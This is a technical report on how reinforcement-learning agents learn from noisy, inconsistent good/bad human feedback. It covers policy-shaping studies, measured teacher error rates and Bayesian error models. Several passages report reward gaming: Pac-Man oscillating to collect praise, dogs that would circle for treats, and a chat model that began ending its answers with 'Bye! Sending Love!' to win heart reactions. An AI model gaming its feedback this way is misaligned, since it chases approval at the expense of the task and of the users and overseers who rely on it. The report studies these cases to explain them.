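# Learning from noisy and inconsistent good/bad human feedback in reinforcement learning

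## Good and bad labels in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions work best. Usually a programmer specifies a numerical reward for success and failure, and the agent looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify the reward, or the agent would take far too long to find any reward by chance. A person can then help by watching the agent and judging its actions as good or bad.

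A label is a single good or bad judgement of an action or a chatbot's answer. This report calls the person who gives it the teacher, though papers also use trainer, annotator or user. Teachers press the wrong button, disagree with each other and change their minds, so an agent that treats every label as correct learns some of their mistakes along with the task. Research on noisy labels aims to describe those errors well enough that an agent can allow for them.

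### A five-by-five game of Pac-Man

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tested a learning method on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent is Pac-Man, and the board has five by five cells, two food pellets and one ghost.

A *state* is everything the agent takes into account about its situation, which here means Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and heading, and which pellets remain. There are at most 25 × 25 × 4 × 4 = 10,000 states. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action: −1 for every time step, +10 for a pellet, +500 for clearing the board and −500 for losing to the ghost. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

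The remaining term is the *Q-value*, the total reward the agent can expect from taking a given action in a given state and then following its policy. Later rewards count for a little less. Griffith and colleagues multiplied each reward by 0.99 for every step of delay.

Suppose one pellet remains, two cells to Pac-Man's right, and the ghost is in the cell to his left. Suppose also that the ghost stays out of the way after this move and Pac-Man plays the rest of the game perfectly. Going right loses 1 point now and gains 509 on the next move (10 + 500 − 1), so its Q-value is −1 + 0.99 × 509, or about 503. Going up is safe but adds two moves to the trip, so its Q-value is about 491. Going left loses the game and has a Q-value of −501.

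Griffith and colleagues used a program as the teacher. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the program with 26 people, who watched recorded games and pressed "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one. If Pac-Man goes up and the teacher presses "c", how the agent should use that label depends on what the teacher meant by it.

### Three readings of a label

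The most literal way to use a label is to treat it as reward. "Correct" becomes a positive number, "bad" becomes its negative, and the agent maximises the total reward. The labels don't determine how large the number should be, so Griffith and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept whichever worked best, which was 100 for Pac-Man. With that value, one "correct" label changes the reward for moving up from −1 to +99, and ordinary Q-value updates then spread the gain back to the states from which Pac-Man can reach the current one.

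Pac-Man can therefore gain more by moving back and forth than by finishing the game. Suppose a teacher presses "c" at each step towards the pellet and nothing at each step away. Ignoring the ghost, when Pac-Man is two cells from the pellet, finishing the game is worth about 702, while stepping back and forth forever is worth about 4,925. Griffith and colleagues saw similar behaviour when labels were rare or often wrong, with Pac-Man oscillating between neighbouring cells until the ghost approached.

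A teacher could close the loophole by punishing each backward step as hard as they praise each forward one, but people don't seem to do this. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to walk home along a path without entering the garden. The participants rated single steps on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The researchers added up each person's ratings around a loop that follows the path and doubles back through the garden. The sum was positive for 36 of the 39, so a dog that maximised treats would circle for ever. The participants also thought dogs were far-sighted enough to notice, with 92 percent saying that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

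On the second reading, the label is a judgement of the action. "Correct" means that the teacher would have wanted this move in this state. If the teacher is right 70 percent of the time, as Cederborg and colleagues assumed, one "correct" label raises the probability that "up" is a good move here from 0.5 to 0.7, without changing the Q-values or affecting other states. Pac-Man gains nothing by circling, because the label is treated as evidence rather than reward. Advise, the method that Griffith and colleagues built for turning labels into action probabilities, uses this reading. Cederborg and colleagues also consider it the more plausible account of what people do. To produce labels that an agent could safely maximise, a teacher would have to estimate whole sequences of future reward, so that the penalty for a move that creates a problem outweighs all the later praise for limiting the damage.

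The behavior of Ho's dog trainers only partly supports this. Seventeen of them rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. Another seventeen rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even when the dog was walking away from the door. An agent that took the second group's praise to mean that a step was right would learn the wrong behavior.

In the third reading, "good" means better than what the agent has been doing lately. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) expresses this with a standard quantity called the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where s is the state, a is the action, and V(s) is the average Q-value in that state under the agent's current policy. In the example, the Q-values of the three moves stay fixed, but their advantages depend on Pac-Man's current policy.

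| Move | Q-value | Advantage while Pac-Man nearly always goes left | Advantage once it nearly always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the ghost | −501 | 0 | −1,004 |
| Up, the detour | 491 | +992 | −12 |
| Right, straight to the pellet | 503 | +1,004 | 0 |

A teacher who comments on progress will press "c" for the detour early in training and "b" for the same detour later. If the learner treats these labels as rewards, +100 and −100 cancel. If it treats them as verdicts, they also cancel, so the probability that the detour is right returns to 0.5 and one of the presses is taken to be a mistake. If it treats them as comments on progress, both are correct and useful, since the "c" drew Pac-Man away from the ghost and the "b" then pushed it off the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, treats labels in this last way, raising the probability of the action just taken after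 praise and lowering it after blame.

Whether a label is wrong depends on the reading, and an agent usually can't know in advance which reading its teacher has in mind. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for one algorithm that works under all three readings. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, they proved that a modified COACH converges under each. But the proofs assume a teacher who follows the chosen reading without error, so they don't address noise.

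### Four sources of wrong or conflicting labels

Papers use the word "noise" for at least four different things, and collecting more labels cures only part of this.

The simplest kind of labeling error is a slip, in which the teacher knows the right answer but presses the wrong key. Griffith and colleagues assume that all errors are like this. They call the probability that a label is correct its consistency, C, so the error rate ε is 1 − C. Slips that occur independently average out. If C is 0.7, the majority of three labels on the same move is right 78 percent of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92 percent of the time. Labels carry no information only when C is 0.5. A teacher who is usually wrong still helps if the agent knows this and can reverse the labels.

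Late presses are harder to deal with than other slips. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and its label at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a label could arrive 6 to 24 decisions after the one it referred to. If the delay is regular, collecting more labels doesn't help, because they keep being assigned to the wrong action, but shifting each label back in time corrects the error. Cederborg and colleagues avoided the problem by making Pac-Man pause briefly after each move.

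When a teacher has a mistaken belief about the task, more labels from that teacher won't average out the resulting errors. In Cederborg and colleagues' version of the game, the ghost never steps back onto the cell it has just left, so following close behind it is safe. A teacher who doesn't know this will label the move bad every time Pac-Man tries it. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again, although their algorithm treats each label as independent. Ten more labels from this teacher would therefore make the agent more confident in the wrong judgment. Other teachers can help, if most of them don't share the mistake. Even a teacher who is right 90 percent of the time overall may still be wrong nearly every time in this one situation.

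Teachers may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose that 60 percent of teachers like Pac-Man to take the short route past the ghost and 40 percent think it reckless. Their pooled labels will look exactly like those of a single teacher who labels correctly 60 percent of the time (C = 0.6), yet nobody has made an error. With more labels, the agent will learn the majority's preference and ignore the minority's. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for simulated walking and running robots. Its method sorts users into a few groups according to how they label stretches of movement as good or bad, and trains one policy per group. Pooling labels within each group still reduces the effect of mistakes, without combining the labels of users who want different things.

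Finally, a single teacher changes over time. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that most models of human feedback are static, although a person's knowledge, energy and motivation all change during a session. Standards change too, so a teacher may label the same detour good at first and bad later. If the labels are averaged over the whole session, many old ones can outweigh the recent ones that reflect the teacher's current standards. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 system that converted labels into rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. The system learned useful policies while the labels stayed consistent and worse ones when they drifted.

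The four are hard to tell apart in practice because each can produce a mixture of "good" and "bad" labels on the same action. Distinguishing them requires extra information, such as who gave each label and when.

### Labels and comparisons

In much of the work on human feedback, the teacher instead compares two behaviours, or two answers, and picks the better one. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a rating as a value attached to one behaviour and a comparison as an ordering of two. A good/bad label is the simplest kind of rating. They attribute the popularity of comparisons to a common assumption that people find them easier. The terms can mislead readers, since Kim and colleagues, for instance, call their good/bad labels "preferences".

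Labeling single actions and comparing pairs of actions can lead to different errors. To label an action, a teacher needs a threshold for what counts as good. If the threshold rises, some labels change from good to bad, while the ranking of two actions can stay the same. The usual model for comparisons depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, whereas a model trained on labels must also get the level of the scores right. Labels also allow two kinds of mistake, calling a good action bad and calling a bad action good, and a lenient teacher may make far more of the second. The order of the two options in a comparison is arbitrary, so a single error rate is a more natural starting point there.

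### Where people give such labels

Comparisons are awkward to collect outside a laboratory. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of a product would have to stop and compare several answers, whereas they naturally click on or like a single answer.

Games remain a common test bed, from small Pac-Man boards to Minecraft. In robotics, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies with human participants and finds ratings alongside preferences, corrections and demonstrations. It also reports a virtual reality experiment in which 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on whether it kept enough distance. People whom the system prompted for feedback gave about nine labels each, 93 percent of them positive. People who chose when to give feedback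 gave about five, 78 percent of them positive, and their labels were much more closely related to how safe they felt. Coroiu and colleagues suspect that the prompts led to more positive labels because they appeared just as the robot finished a delivery.

The largest supply of good/bad labels now comes from chat products. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta logs thumbs-up, thumbs-down and heart reactions to its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on comparisons by paid annotators for training. Such labels are also scarce. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one message in a thousand receives a heart in Meta's assistant. When they trained a model too hard to maximise the predicted chance of a heart,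 it began ending its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!"

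## How teachers differ and how often they are wrong

Researchers can't measure how often heart reactions in chat logs are wrong, because nobody can check them against a right answer. They need a task whose right answers they know in advance. The fullest measurements come from *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), in which people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats.

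The dog starts in the middle of a field. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of 12 points, three along each edge, and the dog runs to one of the four edges. If it picks the edge the rat is coming from, the rat flees. Otherwise the rat gets into the field. The teacher can reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ends the session by pressing a button once the dog seems to have learned. Exactly one edge is right for each rat. The dog's move doesn't affect where the next rat appears, so the teacher can judge each move on its own.

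### Four ways of labelling

Loftin and colleagues first ran two studies with volunteers from a game design class and a computer science mailing list at North Carolina State University, and from two online communities of dog trainers. They then ran experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers there got $0.25, plus a bonus if the dog learned at least 90 percent of the right moves.

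For each session, the researchers calculated what share of the dog's correct moves the teacher labelled, and what share of its wrong moves. Splitting each share at one half gives four strategies. The Mechanical Turk column below gives totals for the three experiments that varied the agent's appearance.

| Strategy | Labels most correct moves | Labels most wrong moves | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
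|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | yes | yes | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | yes | no | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | no | yes | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | no | no | 3 | 10 |

A teacher's strategy determines what it means when they give no feedback. If the teacher mainly rewards correct moves, an unlabelled move was probably wrong, but if the teacher mainly punishes mistakes, it was probably right. Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms, SABL and I-SABL, on this idea. An agent that ignores unlabelled moves would have lost usable information in 131 of the 227 volunteer sessions. It would have lost some in the balanced sessions too, since a teacher counts as balanced even when they label 95 percent of correct moves and 55 percent of wrong ones.

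Experience with real dogs partly explains why the volunteers held back punishment so much more than the paid workers. Many dog trainers work mostly with treats, and in the first volunteer study, people with more training experience were significantly more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. The pattern was less clear in the second study, but only four of its participants had no experience to compare against. The bonus may also have influenced the paid workers, because labelling every move is the obvious way to secure it. However, tripling the bonus to $0.75 raised the share of balanced sessions only from 85 to 88 percent.

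Loftin and colleagues also expected people to be gentler with a dog than with an object. They replaced the dog and rat with a robot and a battery, a snake and a bird, or an arrow and a square. The mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between the dog and the robot, or between the snake and the arrow. In two smaller experiments the dog cried out when punished, and 24 percent of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 14 and 10 percent with a silent dog. These differences weren't significant either, though they fit the idea that people are gentler with an animal they feel sympathy for.

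### Changing strategy midway

To see whether people kept to one strategy, the researchers split each volunteer session at its midpoint and classified the strategy used in each half. The two halves matched in 122 of 144 sessions (84.7 percent) in the first study and 76 of 83 (91.6 percent) in the second.

The most common switch was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in ten sessions of the first study, while the reverse happened in four. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was mostly right, teachers began punishing its remaining mistakes. One participant described doing this on purpose, tolerating early errors because the dog was new to the task and punishing later ones once it "had 'learned' what the correct action was."

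These figures probably overstate how constant people are. Another participant at first rewarded every correct run and later rewarded correct runs only at random, ignoring the wrong ones throughout. This teacher's silence meant "wrong" at first but very little later. But as long as they still rewarded more than half of the correct runs, the table would count both halves of the session as reward-focused and show no switch.

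### Error rates in an easy task

The volunteers' estimated error rate was 0.085, or about one label in twelve. In the Mechanical Turk experiment with dogs and robots, it was 0.034, or about one in thirty. Both are far below the 0.3 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed for their Pac-Man teachers.

The estimates cover only explicit labels, because nobody can tell whether a silence was a mistake. A teacher who says nothing after a correct run may be saving effort, may have looked away, or may think the dog went the wrong way. This matters most for the reward-focused sessions, where teachers who misjudge a correct run as wrong usually do nothing, so the error isn't counted. Their errors are counted mainly when they press "reward" after a wrong run. For more than half of the volunteer sessions, the 0.085 therefore mainly reflects bad actions labelled as good.

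The sample also leaves out people who gave up. Loftin and colleagues kept a session only if the teacher declared it finished, and in the first study 71 of 126 volunteers finished at least one. When they counted strategies among Mechanical Turk workers, they also dropped sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the right moves, to exclude workers doing the minimum for their pay. If they estimated the error rate from the same sessions, this exclusion would explain some of the gap between 0.034 and 0.085, and the gap would not show that paid workers are more careful.

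Participants' comments suggest two causes of error. One participant kept "hitting the wrong buttons" at first, and another was frustrated because their timing was off. The dog-chasing task gives people two seconds per move, which limited the effect of bad timing.

It did much more damage in a faster task. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The best policy is to always accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. Ten students who had heard this explained said yes or no to the car's last action, with half a second to respond. Ten others told the car which way to accelerate next.

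The second group was right 94.87 percent of the time and the first, which gave yes/no feedback, only 48.47 percent, according to figures from the trial cited in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The first group's accuracy is about what random answers would produce. The group said yes to 66 percent of the actions they labelled, and anyone saying yes that often at random would be right 45 to 50 percent of the time if between a third and a half of the car's actions were correct.

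Bignold and colleagues suspect that late feedback explains the difference. Ignorance of the task can't be the main reason, since both groups had heard the same solution. Advice to go left is still good if it arrives a step late, because the right direction usually stays the same from one step to the next. But a late "no" gets applied to a different action, because an untrained car picks its actions largely at random. The pattern of mistakes fits this explanation. Wrong advice about direction clustered in the middle of the valley, where the right direction changes, while wrong yes/no labels turned up everywhere. With only ten people per group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

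### Several right answers

A teacher's error rate also depends on which actions are counted as correct. In the dog task, only one edge is correct for each rat, but many tasks have several equally good solutions, and a teacher may favour one of them.

In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) looked at whether teachers favour one of several equally good routes. They asked ten graduate students to label an agent walking through two grids, each with two equally short routes to the goal. In one grid, pits lined one of the routes. Six of the students said in interviews afterwards that they had preferred the route away from the pits, mostly because the agent was less likely to fall in. The other four had no preference, and one of them wanted the agent to know more than one path. In the grid without pits, nobody had a preference. Sahni and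 colleagues don't report how closely the students' labels matched the preferences they described.

If a researcher scores these labels against a key that lists only the risky route along the pits, a teacher who praises the safe route is marked wrong for good advice. A key that accepts both routes would be fairer, but it would still count a "bad" on the risky route as a mistake, even though that label is sensible for an agent that sometimes moves at random while it learns. The effect is slight in the small grid because the routes part at a single square. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, a companion paper by the same group, describes a larger grid in which most squares have two right moves. There, a key with one move per square could make a faultless teacher look unreliable.

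### More praise than blame, and praise in advance

The bias towards praise is one of the oldest findings about human teachers. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. The teachers gave rewards with a slider from −1 to 1 instead of two buttons. On average, 69.8 percent of their rewards were positive.

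Thomaz and colleagues checked the first quarter of each session, because an agent deserves more praise as it improves. Sophie was still doing most things wrong at that stage, but most participants were already giving more positive rewards than negative ones. Several said they believed she would learn better that way. The researchers also suggest that people gave up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

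Feedback can be mostly praise even if the teacher never calls a bad action good. A teacher who rewards every correct move and ignores every wrong one gives only praise, all of it accurate. A teacher who praises wrong moves to encourage the learner also gives mostly praise, but much of it is false. An agent should trust the first teacher's praise and discount the second's, but the share of positive labels isn't enough to tell them apart. Loftin and colleagues' data show that the first pattern is common. The percentages from Thomaz and colleagues can't be used to tell which pattern their teachers followed.

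Their participants also rewarded actions Sophie hadn't taken yet. The game let people reward an object by clicking on it. Although the instructions described all rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had achieved nothing with either, so the reward could only be a hint about what to pick up next. For eight participants, fewer than half of their object rewards were for the object Sophie had last used.

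When a teacher uses feedback to hint at a future move, the learner will credit it to whatever the agent did just before. Moving each label back in time helps with late presses but makes this problem worse, and no fixed shift suits a teacher who is sometimes late and sometimes early. Clickable objects invite people to point, so it is less clear how often teachers give such hints with plain good and bad buttons. Many participants stopped using the object rewards once they noticed no effect. But the Pac-Man teachers had only two keys, and Sahni and colleagues still list judging imagined future moves among their faults, along with pressing the wrong button and looking away from the screen.

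Thomaz and colleagues found that people labelled more over the first three quarters of the session, until many were giving about one reward per action. The researchers had expected them to tire and label less. In interviews, the participants explained that they had realised their feedback was working.

### When there is no answer key

The dog task can show slips, bad timing and differences in when people stay silent. It can't show mistaken beliefs or conflicting goals, because there is almost nothing to be mistaken about and everybody wants the rat gone. Teachers also don't have to foresee the consequences of any move. Most tasks worth teaching to a robot leave room for mistaken beliefs and conflicting goals, and require foresight, so 0.034 and 0.085 are poor guides to the error rates there.

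Harder tasks also tend to lack an agreed right answer, and without one researchers can only measure whether labels agree with each other. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 45 Mechanical Turk workers label 100 short clips of a robot arm moving towards a button as good or bad, at their own pace. The workers then labelled the same clips again, without being told the clips were repeated. They gave the same label both times in 76.3 percent of cases.

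If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes at a single rate ε, two labels on the same clip would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and 76.3 percent agreement would put ε at about 0.14. That is higher than in the dog task, even though the workers were under no time pressure and Yu and colleagues chose the task because it was easy to understand. The estimate could be too low, because workers who misjudge a clip the same way twice still agree with themselves, or too high, because workers whose standards shift between viewings can give different labels without making a mistake.

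For 15 of the 45 workers, the overall pattern of labels changed significantly from the first viewing to the second, and 23 of the 45 became more generous by at least five percentage points. The clips were identical both times, so these changes can't be due to the robot improving. The average worker's pattern of labels also differed significantly from those of 58 percent of the other workers.

A finer scale doesn't remove the inconsistency. A second group of 45 rated the same clips from 0 to 10 and gave a clip exactly the same score twice only 25.2 percent of the time. Counting scores within two points of each other as a match raised this to 77.7 percent, about the same as the good/bad group.

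There are few measurements from the last two years, and most use scores instead of good/bad labels. In the most informative study, *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which a player has to find three cards, out of 12 on the table, that fit a rule. Every participant saw the robot make the same choices. They nearly all gave full marks when it succeeded (mean 9.87, standard deviation 0.58), but their scores varied more when it failed (mean 4.20, standard deviation 2.36).

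The participants agreed on the goal but disagreed about what deserves partial credit. Regressions on their scores suggest that nine considered only how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution, seven considered only how many parts of the rule the choice satisfied, and twenty considered both. If they could only answer "good" or "bad", they would presumably agree on every success but disagree about near misses. The error rate would then depend on the action, and in a hard task an agent produces many near misses before its first success.

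Ji and Chen, in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), collected real-time feedback from 50 people on three games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Some moments within one game looked nearly identical but received very different feedback, which they take as strong evidence that people are inconsistent. Some of the difference may instead come from people responding late, as in Mountain Car, because the feedback was given in real time. The plots also show only selected moments, so they don't give an error rate.

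One reason for the shortage is that many researchers never test their methods with people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of methods for learning from human preferences, published between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested on anyone but their authors. That paper's own user study had eight participants. Other researchers pick an error rate and simulate it. Kim and colleagues altered 16 percent of their simulated users' labels in one condition and 28 percent in another, and left real users to future work. Both figures lie between the 3 percent of the Mechanical Turk dog trainers and the 52 percent of the Mountain Car students, but that range is wide enough to include almost any choice.

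## Choosing an error model for the labels

To use an error rate, an agent needs an error model, which gives the probability of each label, "good" or "bad", for a good action and for a bad one. Two models with the same average error can lead the agent to opposite conclusions from the same labels.

### One rate for good and bad actions

In the symmetric error model, the teacher labels good and bad actions correctly with the same probability, C. Griffith and colleagues built Advise on this model in 2013. Kim and colleagues still used it to simulate mistakes in 2026, flipping good and bad labels with the same probability, ε.

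Suppose Pac-Man goes up, and the agent considers the move equally likely to be good or bad. The odds that the move is good (the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad) are then 1. When a label arrives, the agent uses Bayes' rule to multiply the odds by the probability of that label for a good action divided by its probability for a bad action. If each label is correct with probability C, this ratio is C/(1 − C) for a "good" label and (1 − C)/C for a "bad" label. At C = 0.8, each "good" label multiplies the odds by 4 and each "bad" label divides them by 4.

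One good and one bad label therefore cancel exactly. The agent only has to remember the label balance Δ, the number of good labels minus the number of bad ones. Starting from even odds, the odds after all the labels are (C/(1 − C))^Δ, which as a probability is

P(the action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Six good labels and three bad ones count for as much as three good labels alone. At C = 0.8, either set gives odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985.

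Starting from even odds isn't always sensible. If only one of Pac-Man's four moves is right, each move starts with odds of 1 to 3. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) starts from these odds. A balance of 3 at C = 0.8 then gives odds of about 21 to 1, or a probability of 0.955.

At C = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so a label changes nothing. Below 0.5, a "good" label lowers the odds that the action is good. A teacher with C = 0.2 is as informative as one with C = 0.8 if the agent reverses the labels. If the agent instead assumes C = 0.8 for the teacher with C = 0.2, it will become 98 percent sure that a bad action is good after about five labels on average.

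### The cost of errors in labels

The same rule gives the number of labels an agent needs. Suppose the action is good, and the agent's belief that it is good must rise from 50 to 95 percent, which means odds of at least 19 to 1. At C = 0.8, a balance of 2 gives odds of only 16 to 1, so the agent needs a balance of 3. Each label raises the balance by 1 with probability C and lowers it by 1 otherwise, an average gain of 2C − 1. At C = 0.8 the gain is 0.6 per label, so reaching 3 takes five labels on average.

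| Consistency C | Factor per "good" label | Balance needed for 95 percent | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 74 | 3,700 |

When the teacher's accuracy is near 0.5, halving their advantage over guessing roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, because each label is weaker evidence and more of the labels cancel out. These counts are for a single state-action pair. The small Pac-Man board has up to 40,000 pairs, so even a fairly careful teacher can't give enough labels to settle them all.

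Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, simulated learning from labels alone at several error rates. The robot had to sort eight objects into two zones of a table by whether they were plain or patterned, and, in a separate task, navigate a maze. The simulated teacher preferred one action in each state and labelled every action the robot took, but each label had a fixed chance of being reversed. The robot added a fixed amount to an action's score for each "good" and subtracted the same amount for each "bad", so the score was proportional to the label balance. After 100 steps, the robot stopped trying random actions and always took the highest-scoring one.

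Najar and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per condition and recorded how many steps it took for 99 percent of them to reach the best solution. Without errors, sorting took 503 steps and the maze took 393. These figures rose to 892 and 871 at an error rate of 0.1, and to 4,065 and 5,681 at 0.3. At 0.5, the robot failed to learn either task. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 made sorting 4.6 times slower and the maze 6.5 times slower, not far from the fourfold increase in the table.

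Najar and colleagues conclude that learning works as long as the teacher is right most of the time. That agrees with the theory, but they tested no error rate between 0.3 and 0.5, where the number of labels needed rises fastest.

Their robot did not need a value for C, because picking the action with the highest label balance requires only the assumption that C is above 0.5. The exact value matters when the agent must set its level of confidence, for instance when the labels conflict with what it has learned from reward.

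### Separate rates for good and bad actions

A teacher who wants to encourage a beginner may often call a bad action good but almost never call a good action bad. Modeling this teacher requires two error rates, the false-bad rate α and the false-good rate β. A "good" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by (1 − α)/β, and a "bad" label multiplies them by α/(1 − β). If α and β are equal, this is the symmetric model.

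Suppose a lenient teacher with α = 0.05 and β = 0.4 has given one action five good labels and two bad ones. The agent starts from even odds.

- Each "good" multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.4 = 2.375, so five of them multiply the odds by 75.6.
- Each "bad" multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.6 = 1/12, so two of them divide the odds by 144.
- The final odds are 75.6/144 = 0.52, which is a probability of 0.34.

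The action is probably bad, although five of its seven labels are good. An agent with the symmetric model would use the average error rate, 0.225, and set C to 0.775. Each net "good" label would then multiply the odds that the action is good by 0.775/0.225 = 3.44. With three net "good" labels, the odds would be about 41, and the agent would calculate a 98 percent probability that the action is good.

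The two answers differ because this teacher's praise is weak evidence and their criticism is strong. Getting exactly two bad labels out of seven is unusual for any action, but it would happen 8 percent of the time for a bad action and only 4 percent for a good one.

The label balance is no longer enough, either. All four sets of labels below have a balance of 3.

| Labels | Probability that the action is good, symmetric model (C = 0.775) | Probability that the action is good, two rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.4) |
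|---|---|---|
| 3 good, 0 bad | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 4 good, 1 bad | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 5 good, 2 bad | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 6 good, 3 bad | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The average error of 0.225 also assumes that half of the labelled actions are good. If nine in ten are bad, as they might be early in training, the same teacher mislabels 36.5 percent of all labelled actions. Once nine in ten are good, the teacher mislabels only 8.5 percent. C therefore rises from 0.635 to 0.915, and someone measuring it might conclude that the teacher had become more careful, although neither α nor β had changed.

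Conversely, the overall error rate can stay steady while both α and β change. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), 113 people judged the same 80 pairs of photographs three times in one session, deciding whether each pair showed the same person. Between the first and third rounds, overall accuracy fell only from 81.8 to 80.8 percent, but people became more likely to answer "same". The share of matching pairs they wrongly called different fell from 15 to 7.8 percent, while the share of different faces they wrongly called the same rose from 21.3 to 30.5 percent.

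These judgements were of faces rather than an agent's actions, but they also had two possible answers and a known truth. By the formulas above, a "same" answer multiplied the odds of a match by 4.0 in the first round and by 3.0 in the third. A "different" answer divided those odds by 5.2 in the first round and by 8.9 in the third. A symmetric model would have captured almost none of these differences.

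With two rates, labels carry no information when α + β = 1, because good and bad actions are then equally likely to be labeled "good". For example, a teacher who praises everything has α = 0 and β = 1. If the agent is already right 90 percent of the time, 90 percent of this teacher's labels are correct even though they are uninformative. Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, is therefore a better summary than accuracy. It is 1 for a perfect teacher, 0 for an uninformative one, and negative for one who labels bad actions "good" more often than good actions. In the symmetric model, J equals 2C − 1.

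In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied how J affects an agent that treats labels as rewards. They trained a language model to write Python programs, using automatic tests in place of a teacher and adding artificial errors to the results. The model wrote several programs for each task, and the training method subtracted the group's average reward from each program's reward. This removes any reward that good and bad programs receive equally, so the remaining advantage of good programs is proportional to J. The analysis predicts that errors that leave J positive slow learning without lowering the final accuracy, that a J of 0 leaves the model drifting, and that a negative J makes the model worse. In the experiments, learning did switch direction at J = 0.

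J doesn't replace the two rates, however. It is 0.55 for both the lenient teacher and the symmetric model with C = 0.775, even though these led to completely different conclusions about the seven labels. J describes how strongly the labels push a learner on average, but judging a single action requires knowing which errors the teacher makes.

Researchers haven't settled whether false praise slows training more than false blame at the same J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such automatic checkers, reports one comparison from Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a larger sweep of 25 combinations of α and β. The best test score with α = 0.05 and β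 = 0.4 was 0.887, compared with 0.891 when the two rates were swapped. Nearly every combination was run only once, and the paper warns against reading a general preference into such differences.

### What these models assume about the teacher

Both models treat every error as a slip by a teacher who knows the right answer. Griffith and colleagues argue that, under this assumption, the agent will eventually choose the best action with probability 1 as long as labels keep coming and C isn't 0.5. The guarantee fails if the teacher is mistaken about the action.

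Multiplying the odds also requires independent errors, meaning that a mistake on one label doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. The errors in Najar and colleagues' simulation were independent by design. But a person who labels the same action again has the same beliefs as before and may remember the previous answer, so they may repeat a mistake.

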